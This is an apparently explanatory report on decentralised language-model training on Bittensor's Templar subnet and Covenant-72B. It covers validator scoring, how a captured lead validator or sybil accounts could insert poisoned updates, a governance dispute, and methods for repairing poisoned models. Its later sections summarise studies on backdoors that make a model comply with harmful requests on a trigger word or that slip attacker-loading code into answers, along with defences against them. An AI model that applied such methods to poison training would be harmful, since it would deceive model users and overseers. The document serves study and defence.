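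The quick checks penalise miners that upload nothing, miss the window or use the wrong format. They also test whether a miner is still training the same model as the validator. Each miner reports two values from every block of parameters, and the validator calculates

SyncScore = (1 / αN) · Σ |θ(validator) − θ(miner)|,

where N is the number of values reported and α is the learning rate. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each round moved a parameter up or down by one step of size α, so the score estimates how many steps apart the two models are. A miner fails if its score exceeds 3. Failing the quick checks multiplies μ by 0.75.

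The final score is PeerScore = μ × LossRating. To calculate a miner's share of the pay, the validator subtracts the lowest PeerScore from the miner's own, squares the result and divides it by the sum of these squares for all miners. Suppose there are four miners and the model uses the updates from the best two. Miner C trains well but recently missed the upload window twice, which reduced its μ from 0.8 to 0.45. Miner D copies other miners' work.

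| Miner | μ | LossRating | PeerScore | Share of pay | Weight in the model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 30 | 24.0 | 51% | 1/2 |
| B | 0.80 | 25 | 20.0 | 34% | 1/2 |
| C | 0.45 | 32 | 14.4 | 15% | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | 30 | 3.0 | 0% | 0 |

Lidin and colleagues square the scores so that someone with ten processors earns more by running one strong miner than ten weak ones. But a party could get around this with the earlier trick of training once and sending slightly altered results from five accounts, if it trains on the data assigned to all five. Every account should then pass the comparison with random data, and each update would draw on five times as much training text. Unless the validator also checked for similar updates, the party might take five places in the average instead of one.

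### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

The first run lasted 20,000 rounds. In each round, the validators could test and compare five miners, and the model used the updates of the 15 highest-scoring miners. For comparison, the researchers trained a model of the same size in the usual centralised way, with 15 machines that each processed 400,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per round.

The two models performed about equally well. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions. On PIQA, which tests knowledge of how physical objects behave, Templar's model scored 71.4% and the central model scored 71.9%. On the easier set of ARC science questions, Templar's model scored 59.2% and the central model scored 58.9%. The comparison is per round rather than per token, because miners were free to process more text than the standard program did. Lidin and colleagues estimate that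 Templar's model was trained on 100 to 200 billion tokens, while the central model was trained on 120 billion.

In a separate simulation, the LossRating was correctly higher for a miner that trained on twice as much data and lower for one whose model was three rounds out of date. Neither miner was trying to deceive the validator.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may miss some malicious behaviour entirely, and that a miner can send a single very harmful update before its score falls. The second weakness arises because the validator tests so few miners. If 25 are active and it tests five at random, a miner with a good record has an 80% chance that nobody measures the loss from its update in a given round. The quick checks always include the top 15 miners, but they would not detect a harmful update that was well formed and arrived on time.

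The system scales all the selected updates to the same length (norm) before averaging them, so a miner can't dominate the average by sending very large values. Lidin and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the influence of faulty or malicious miners. A miner could still concentrate its update's length in a few values and outweigh the other 14 updates at those positions. But the system then keeps only the sign of each value in the combined update, so no parameter can move by more than one step per round.

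### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run with the same scoring system. It began on September 12, 2025, and trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each miner had to own or rent at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which few individuals have. At least 70 different participants contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 miners were active at a time, and the model used updates from 16.9 of them, with a limit of 20.

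The miners trained for 20 minutes per round and compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146. Exchanging the updates took about 70 seconds over ordinary internet connections.

The main comparisons are with K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. Both were trained in data centres. The scores are percentages of correct answers, without examples in the prompt:

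| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. It beat both on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, only because a short final training phase on about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality data raised its score from 62.5 to 67.1. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of decentralised training. It does show that strangers' computers can produce a model roughly as good as data-centre models of this size from a few years earlier. Anthropic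 co-founder Jack Clark judged in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449*, that users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

These scores are weak evidence of training integrity, because a backdoor can leave both the loss and the benchmark results unchanged.

### One validator decides what enters the model

Several validators score Templar's miners, and Yuma Consensus combines their scores to set the miners' pay. In the 2025 design, however, the validator with the most stake alone supplies the list of miners whose updates the others should average. It also supplies the checkpoints that miners load when they join late or restart. Lidin and colleagues adopted this arrangement for simplicity and note that later versions could decentralise both tasks.

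This lowers the amount of stake an attacker needs. Suppose four validators hold 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of the stake. Under Gauntlet, the largest can choose every update, whereas under Yuma Consensus it can't raise its own miners' consensus scores without support from others. A rival could take its place by acquiring slightly more than 30%, or by persuading token holders to delegate that much. According to Bittensor's documentation, a validator's stake weight on a subnet is the number of subnet tokens staked to it plus its staked TAO multiplied by a factor, currently 0.18. A validator with 50,000 subnet tokens and 100,000 TAO would therefore have a weight of 68,000.

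The role may not pass to a new validator automatically. *Checkpoint-One*, Covenant AI's progress report on the 72-billion-parameter run, assigns the checkpoints to the validator with the largest stake "or the most trustworthy one", but doesn't explain who judges trustworthiness. If the operators can overrule the stake ranking, an outside buyer would find it harder to capture the position, but the run would depend more on the operators.

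The larger run seems to have kept the same arrangement. In the 2026 paper, Lidin and colleagues describe a validator that scores the updates, selects the contributors each round and broadcasts the selection to the network. They do not describe a vote on the selection or a way for other validators to overrule it. The system now limits large updates by scaling them relative to the median norm. The formula for combining updates no longer includes the sign step, so the limit of one step per parameter appears to be gone.

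### What a captured validator could do

A dishonest lead validator could fill the list with its own accounts. It would need only one poisoned update, submitted in slightly different versions. Scaling the updates to equal length would not help, since all 15 or 20 would push the model in the same direction. As in the earlier ten-client example, the average would be computed correctly from bad inputs.

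Excluding honest miners would do less harm here than in the digit experiment, where one client held all the images of a digit. Templar's miners all draw on the same public dataset, so losing a few mainly slows training. The exclusion would also easily pass as routine, because an average of about 7.5 active miners per round were left out of the 72-billion-parameter run for reasons that included failed checks and low-quality updates.

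The lead validator could also alter a checkpoint. About 17 miners contributed at a time, but at least 70 contributed over the whole run, so most of them probably joined late and started from a checkpoint. The synchronisation check compares only two values per block of parameters, so an altered checkpoint that matched the real model at those points would pass. However, miners that had been training throughout would have the correct model and could discover the difference by comparing complete copies.

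A validator can also disrupt the run by accident. Covenant AI reported that the size of the 72-billion-parameter model made the validator unstable, with problems such as running out of memory, and that this could leave participants out of sync. The team changed the software to keep the validator running.

Some safeguards would remain if someone captured the lead validator. The other validators would still set most of the rewards if they held most of the stake, so an honest miner left off the lead validator's list could keep earning money. The updates are also public and timestamped, so anyone with suitable hardware could test them and compare the results with that list. As long as the files remained available, they could also repeat the averaging from an older checkpoint to check whether it produced the official model.

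But misconduct would be hard to prove. In PoCQ, a false vote contradicts numbers that the voter has signed. A Gauntlet ranking depends on which miners the validator happened to test and which text samples it used, so two honest validators can produce different lists. A validator that excluded a competitor could say it did so because of a few poor results.

Miners that noticed a bad list would also be penalized for ignoring it. Suppose a miner averages the updates it considers best instead of the official ones, and 20% of its parameters then move in the opposite direction from the validator's. Each of these parameters ends up two steps away from the validator's value, so the miner's SyncScore could rise by 0.4 per round and exceed the limit of 3 after eight rounds. The system would then treat the dissenting miner as faulty. The penalty keeps the miners' models synchronized, as averaging requires,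 but it makes the lead validator's copy correct by definition. To replace a dishonest validator, the miners would have to agree among themselves to follow another one, or enough token holders would have to move their stake.

The company running the subnet also shaped the model through normal developer decisions made outside the consensus process. During the 72-billion-parameter run, it paused the planned reduction of the learning rate because fewer miners than expected were taking part, and later reduced the size of the combined updates when progress slowed. It also chose the data and, after the main run, trained the model further offline to produce the chat version.

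### Signs of manipulation

Neither paper describes a specific attempt to manipulate the choice of updates or counts malicious miners. The 2025 paper mentions the effect of scaling on faulty or malicious miners, and the 2026 paper mentions filtering out submissions that looked low-quality or copied, but neither separates attacks from honest mistakes. This filtering would not reveal misconduct by the lead validator, who does the filtering.

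Accounts of the subnet's other work suggest that miners looked for weaknesses. In TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF*, Dare recalls that early Templar miners behaved unpredictably and were free to attack the system or optimise for its rewards in unexpected ways. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* reports that miners "broke" the first version of Crusades, a separate competition on the subnet, within a day. Neither account is evidence of an attack on the 1.2-billion or 72-billion-parameter model.

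### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On April 9, 2026, after the model was finished, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes Dare's statement on X. Dare wrote that Bittensor's central promise was that no single entity controls the network, and called that promise "a lie." Three people, known as the Triumvirate, manage the keys needed to upgrade the chain. According to Dare, Steeves effectively controlled all three and made changes without consulting anyone.

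Dare also accused Steeves of four specific actions: suspending emissions to Covenant's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its own community channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and putting pressure on the company through large, visible token sales. Steeves replied on X the next day, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026):

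| Dare's charge | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Suspended emissions | "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions"; he had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets, which affected emissions as any sale does |
| Removed moderation powers | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting critical posts, later restored the ability and never removed the moderator role |
| Declared infrastructure obsolete | He did not know what this referred to, and Dare had closed his own channels |
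| Used token sales as pressure | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

Steeves did not respond to the broader charge that he controlled the Triumvirate.

The two accounts of the emissions may partly describe the same events. Since emissions follow investors' money, a large holder can reduce a subnet's share by selling, without any special access to the chain. Dare could experience this as punishment, while Steeves could truthfully say that he had only sold tokens. The public record of the sales can't show whether he meant to put pressure on the company.

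Steeves said he had sold because the subnets were not running and were burning (destroying instead of paying out) nearly all of their miners' rewards. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* supports the claim about burning for Templar, which burned 50% during the 72-billion-parameter run and at least 95% afterwards. But its leaders did this deliberately because there was no full model to train between runs, though the Crusades competition was still going on.

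Dare had a financial interest in the dispute too. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* cites blockchain records showing that he sold subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, within hours of the announcement. TAO's price fell 15% in two hours. Many in the Bittensor community accused him of abandoning his investors, though some critics conceded that his governance concerns had merit.

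Both men sold tokens, Steeves temporarily restricted Dare's moderation powers, and Covenant AI left. Reports from the time do not establish that Steeves suspended emissions by any other means or controlled the Triumvirate. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, a German report on the accusations, noted that nobody had independently confirmed them. None of the four charges concerned the choice of updates or tampering with the model.

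Steeves responded to the departure by proposing "lock-based subnet ownership", under which control of a subnet would depend on how long its team locked up its tokens. Investors would see in advance that an owner was preparing to sell and could support a different team.

### Who runs the chain

The dispute drew attention to the chain beneath the subnets. Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, a disclosure filing on Bittensor as of October 2026, describes the chain as proof of authority. The Rao Foundation, which develops the core software, operates the nodes that produce and finalise blocks. The Triumvirate can pause or upgrade the chain with two of its three keys, and token holders have no vote on upgrades. The filing lists a "Senate" of large stakeholders among the governing bodies but notes that it does not exist in the chain's code.

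These details support Dare's general claim that control of the chain is concentrated, but not his claim that Steeves holds that control. According to Blockworks, the members of the Triumvirate are employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which Steeves led until February 2026, and their names are not public. The filing lists Steeves as a core developer at the Rao Foundation and names no other officers there. By September, a press release from the Bittensor conference organiser Bittensor Commons (2026) described him as CEO of another company, Affine. His statement that he could not suspend emissions may well be correct for one person acting alone, but two keyholders acting together could change the rules for emissions, and outsiders can't check how independent the keyholders are of him.

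Controlling the chain gives an attacker less direct influence over the trained model than controlling the lead validator. The updates and checkpoints are in cloud storage, so the chain's operators can't rewrite them. But the chain records stakes, scores and the keys for reading the miners' storage. A dishonest block producer could leave out a miner's registration or a validator's scores. An upgrade could also change how the chain counts stake, and therefore which validator has the most.

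Bittensor plans to replace proof of authority with nominated proof of stake, in which token holders use their stake to back the nodes that produce blocks. It also plans to introduce on-chain voting. Blockworks reports a target of about a year for the first change, while a roadmap that Steeves published in June 2026 gives a target of around December 2027 for full decentralisation. Neither change would by itself affect who selects the updates in a run like Covenant-72B, because the subnet's own software determines that.

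## What manipulated consensus does to the finished model, and whether it can be undone

Accuracy is the easiest property of a finished model to test, but manipulated consensus can do several kinds of damage that an ordinary accuracy test would miss:

| Damage | How manipulation causes it | Would an ordinary accuracy test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost accuracy | A captured vote admits noisy or reversed updates, or long forks waste training | Usually, if there is something to compare the result with |
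| Failure to converge | Attackers force restarts or admit bad updates round after round | Yes, although the cause may be unclear |
| Backdoor | Dishonest validators or block producers admit a backdoored update | No |
| Skewed model | Bad-mouthing or omission shuts out participants with unusual data | Only if it reports each group separately |
| False record | Attackers rewrite blocks or forge training logs, or a leader records a false average | No |

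Large drops in performance, such as PoCQ's collapse when half of the nodes were attackers, are easy to notice. Smaller drops are harder to recognise in a live run because nobody trains a copy of the model without attackers for comparison, so a model that is three points worse may just look mediocre.

A false record does not necessarily make a model worse. Forging a training log for a copied model, for example, leaves its accuracy unchanged. The harm comes later, when someone relies on the record to audit or repair the model. If the ledger attributes a poisoned update to the wrong account, the repair will remove an honest participant's work and leave the attacker's in place.

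### One hospital's exclusion barely changes the average

Suppose five hospitals with 2,000 patients each train a model to diagnose diseases from scans. Of the 10,000 patients, 100 have a rare disease, and 95 of those are at hospital E. The committee votes E out, either through bad-mouthing or because its updates look unusual. Assume that the model recognises 80% of the rare cases if E takes part and 10% if it does not, and that it diagnoses 95% of all other patients correctly either way. On 10,000 new patients with the same mix of diseases, the results would be:

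| | With hospital E | Without hospital E |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among 100 patients with the rare disease | 80 | 10 |
| Correct among 9,900 other patients | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.85% | 94.15% |

Overall accuracy falls by only 0.7 points, which could pass for chance variation between runs. If the other four hospitals test the model on their own patients, they would see a drop of about 0.04 points, because their 8,000 patients include only five of the rare cases. Reporting accuracy for each disease would reveal the problem only if the test data included enough of these cases, and E holds nearly all of them.

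Honest validators can make the same mistake. *FedPCA* (2025) explains that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have higher losses. Giving high-loss clients less weight therefore loses rare data, while giving them more weight lets in wrong labels. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that reward schemes can penalize honest participants whose data do not fit the dominant pattern.

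A recent experiment shows how far rare categories can fall behind the average even when no client is voted out. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, trained a model to recognise nine types of attack in network traffic. Ten clients added random noise to protect their data, and the server combined their updates with the coordinate-wise median. The overall F1 score fell from 0.95 without noise to 0.74 under the strongest privacy setting, but the detection rate for the worst category fell much further, from 75% to 21% of the rate for the best. The model caught 52.5% of one rare type of attack and 20% of another, though the 20% is one case out of five.

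The noise probably caused most of this damage, since the median performed much better without it. The clients also had similar data, which makes rare patterns easier to preserve. Tory and colleagues expect worse results when one client holds most of the rare cases, as hospital E does.

### What a harmful contribution can do to a language model

Three recent studies measured what happens when a harmful contribution gets into decentralised language-model training. None involved an attack on a blockchain's consensus, but they show what could happen if consensus fails to filter out such contributions. The first two studies come mainly from Gensyn, the company behind Verde.

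In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a model into four stages, each a group of layers run by a different computer, much as IOTA does. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled only the second stage, so it had no direct access to the text going into the model or coming out. Before training, it prepared a version of its layers that would make the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger word appeared. It then gradually blended that version into the shared model.

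With the trigger word in the prompt, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely fell from 80% to 6%. Validation loss was almost the same as in a run without the attack, so routine monitoring would not have detected it. After additional safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests, although the same training erased a backdoor that the attacker had added all at once at the start. Further honest training is therefore an unreliable way to remove a backdoor. The test used a single small model and no defence, and the attacker needed to know in advance which layers it would control.

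*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and learns from those that earn a reward. The nodes exchange answers instead of model updates. The reward depends on the format and the final result, but it reinforces every word of a successful answer. An attacker can therefore put something harmful in the middle of a correct solution and still pass the accuracy check.

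In the main tests, one of four nodes was malicious. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters for 100 iterations and measured how often the honest nodes' models picked up the planted behaviour. They also tried two defences. One checks whether the shared model could plausibly have generated each word of an answer, and the other uses a separate, larger language model to judge the answer.

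| Planted behaviour | Result without a defence | Plausibility check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase in maths solutions | In almost 100% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| The claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Failed | Stopped it only after about 50 iterations |
| Code that loads the attacker's software | In more than 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
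| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

The judge model also rejected about 25% of the correct solutions that came with the maths dataset. If all nodes ran the same model with reproducible arithmetic like Verde's, they could regenerate each answer exactly and reject any that differed. Blagoev and colleagues did not test this, and their attackers did not try to evade either defence.

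The third study, *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), followed a backdoor as it spread among 16 nodes connected without a central server. Each node fine-tuned a language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters by training an adapter, a small set of added parameters. In every round, each node averaged its adapter with those of its three neighbours. One attacker trained its adapter to make the model refuse ordinary requests that contained a trigger word.

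By the end of the 24 rounds, the attacker's neighbours refused 48% to 63% of such requests on average, although they had never trained on a poisoned example. Their loss on ordinary text did not reveal the backdoor. In one of the four settings, the loss was 1.236 with the backdoor and 1.239 when the nodes rejected everything the attacker sent.

The researchers' defence, CHORUS, tests an adapter's behaviour in two ways. In the first test, each neighbour puts an example refusal in a prompt and measures how readily the adapter copies it, because backdoored adapters do so more often than clean ones. The neighbours that received the same adapter then vote. In the second, they search the adapter for memorised refusal phrases and share what they find, but each neighbour makes its own decision. A node rejects an adapter that fails either test.

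CHORUS reduced the attack's success rate among the attacker's neighbours to at most 2.2%. It caught every backdoored adapter in the main tests and rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones, whereas an existing method rejected more than a third. However, it made training take three to four times as long.

The vote requires an honest majority among each node's neighbours. If two of a node's three neighbours are attackers, they could vote together to make the third reject an honest node's adapter. Further tests included up to three attackers, but no honest node had more than one as a neighbour. CHORUS also tests specifically for refusals, so it would probably need a different test to find a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests.

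### Why removing the bad update is not enough

A ledger can show who submitted each update and when, but subtracting the bad ones is not enough to repair the model. Honest clients calculated their later updates from a model that already contained the damage.

Suppose the ideal value of a model's single parameter is 10, and in each round the honest clients move it half of the remaining distance. Starting from 0, three honest rounds give 5, 7.5 and 8.75. Now suppose that an attacker gets an update of −8 accepted in round 1:

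| Round | Honest update | Attacker's update | Model after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −8 | −3 |
| 2 | +6.5 | – | 3.5 |
| 3 | +3.25 | – | 6.75 |

Subtracting the −8 at this point gives 14.75, and so does starting again from 0 and adding up the stored honest updates. That is further from the correct 8.75 than the damaged model is, because the honest clients had already corrected much of the damage, and their corrections stay in the model after the attack is removed.

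The problem is just as serious in real models. When Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) replayed only the stored updates of honest clients on four datasets in *FedRecover*, the resulting models did little better than random guessing.

### Rollback

The simplest repair is to return to a checkpoint from before the attack and resume training without the attackers. This requires a complete copy of the old model. If the ledger holds only a hash, participants can use it to check that a saved copy is genuine, but they can't reconstruct a lost model from it.

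To restore a clean earlier model, someone also has to know when the attack began. In the CHORUS experiments, the attacker sent backdoored adapters from the first round, but in one setting its neighbours showed almost no sign of the backdoor for about ten rounds. A checkpoint from round 8 might therefore pass a test and still contain the beginnings of the backdoor. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) describes Crab, a method that estimates how strongly the malicious clients influenced each stored model and returns to the most recent one whose estimate is below a set limit.

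Rollback also discards the honest work done since the checkpoint. In the Covenant-72B run, going back 100 rounds would have thrown away about 35 hours of work by roughly 17 miners.

### Replay with corrected updates

The safest option is to retrain from the beginning with only the honest clients, but they must still be available and have their data, and they have to do all the work again. FedRecover reduces their work by estimating what each honest client would have sent if the attack had not happened:

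new update ≈ old update + H · (recovered model − old model).

Here H describes how the client's update changes when the model changes. In the example, H is −0.5 because the honest update shrinks by 0.5 for every 1 that the model rises. The old update in round 2 was 6.5, computed when the model was at −3. The recovered model is at 5, so the estimate is 6.5 − 0.5 × (5 − (−3)) = 2.5. This brings the model to 7.5, where it would have been without the attack.

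For a neural network, H is an enormous matrix that the server can only approximate, and the errors build up. In FedRecover, the server therefore collects real updates from clients in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, in the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate looks abnormal. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) uses a similar combination of stored history and periodic real updates.

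Cao and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. The backdoor worked every time before recovery and 1% of the time afterward. The recovered model misclassified 7% of ordinary images. Full retraining gave the same results, but the honest clients did 88% less work with the recovery method.

The server must have stored the global model and every client's update from every round. For a model with 72 billion parameters and 17 contributors, the uncompressed updates would take about 4.9 terabytes per round at four bytes per parameter. Compression like that used for Covenant-72B would reduce this to a few dozen gigabytes per round, but a long run would still need a very large amount of storage.

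### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning starts from the damaged model and tries to remove the influence of particular data or participants. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes FAUN, which needs much less history. The server averages each malicious client's last ten updates and uses a small set of clean data to adjust the result towards the most harmful direction it can find. It subtracts this direction from the model during the first ten rounds of recovery, while the honest clients continue training. The honest clients then train normally for another 40 rounds.

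In the main test, six of 20 clients had planted a backdoor in a digit classifier:

| | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recovery | 99.8% | 97.8% | – |
| Full retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 seconds |
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 seconds |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 seconds |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 seconds |

The backdoored model was exactly as accurate as the retrained one. FedRecover took longer than full retraining because it shifts work from the clients to the server. After a different attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.3%, FAUN raised it to 82.2%, compared with 84.5% for retraining.

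These results are encouraging, but the models were small and the server already knew which clients were malicious. *MUBox* (2025) found that even when a model's owner knows exactly which training examples were poisoned, the success of unlearning varies widely with the type and setting of the attack. FAUN also relies on a trusted server with clean data, and a blockchain network may have neither.

Attackers can also interfere with the repair. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025), malicious clients sent specially designed updates during unlearning, so the model remained poisoned afterwards. The paper also presents a defence that withstood this attack. *FedMUA* (2025) describes clients that misuse requests to delete their own data. By choosing which data the model forgets, an attacker could make it give someone else a low credit rating.

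### Who has to approve the repair

A blockchain network can restore an earlier checkpoint of a model by adding a new entry that makes it current, which leaves the chain's history unaltered. But the nodes that approve this entry are usually the ones that accepted the bad update. If attackers still control the vote, they can block the repair or approve a false repair that removes an honest hospital's contributions. On Templar, miners who rejected the lead validator's checkpoint would have to act together, or the run would split into two models.

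The repair is more complicated when the ledger contains many models built on one another. *BlockFUL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with two chains. An archive chain keeps every version for auditors, while a live chain shows participants only the latest versions. The live chain uses chameleon hashes, which let anyone with a secret key replace an entry without changing its hash. The committee members hold the key, and all of them must approve a change.

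Liu and colleagues tested two ways of correcting the later models, using image data. In the first, the clients retrain each affected model in turn, and the committee approves every model separately. This removed nearly all ability to recognise the unwanted data and left accuracy on the rest at 94.7%. The second calculates a correction for the first model and passes a weaker version to its descendants, so 50 affected models need one approval instead of 50. This method was less accurate, with accuracy on the remaining data at 77.7% for one type of network.

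If every committee member must approve a repair, one dishonest member can block it, but a majority rule would let a captured committee rewrite the live chain. The archive would at least preserve evidence of the change. Liu and colleagues assume that participants follow the protocol, so their experiments do not show how well the design would work with a dishonest committee.

Other systems use chameleon hashes, including the "proof of unlearning" protocol in *Blockchain-enabled Trustworthy Federated Unlearning* (2024). The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes such ledgers as tamper-resistant logs of deletions. A log can show that the network approved a deletion, but finding out whether a backdoor is gone still requires testing the model.

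None of these methods can repair the exclusion of hospital E, because there is no harmful update to remove. Even if the network had kept E's rejected updates, it could not simply add them now, because E calculated them from older versions of the model. The hospital would have to rejoin and train on the current version, and its updates would need enough weight in the average for its 95 cases to make a difference. Anyone who had already downloaded the model would still have the version that misses the disease.
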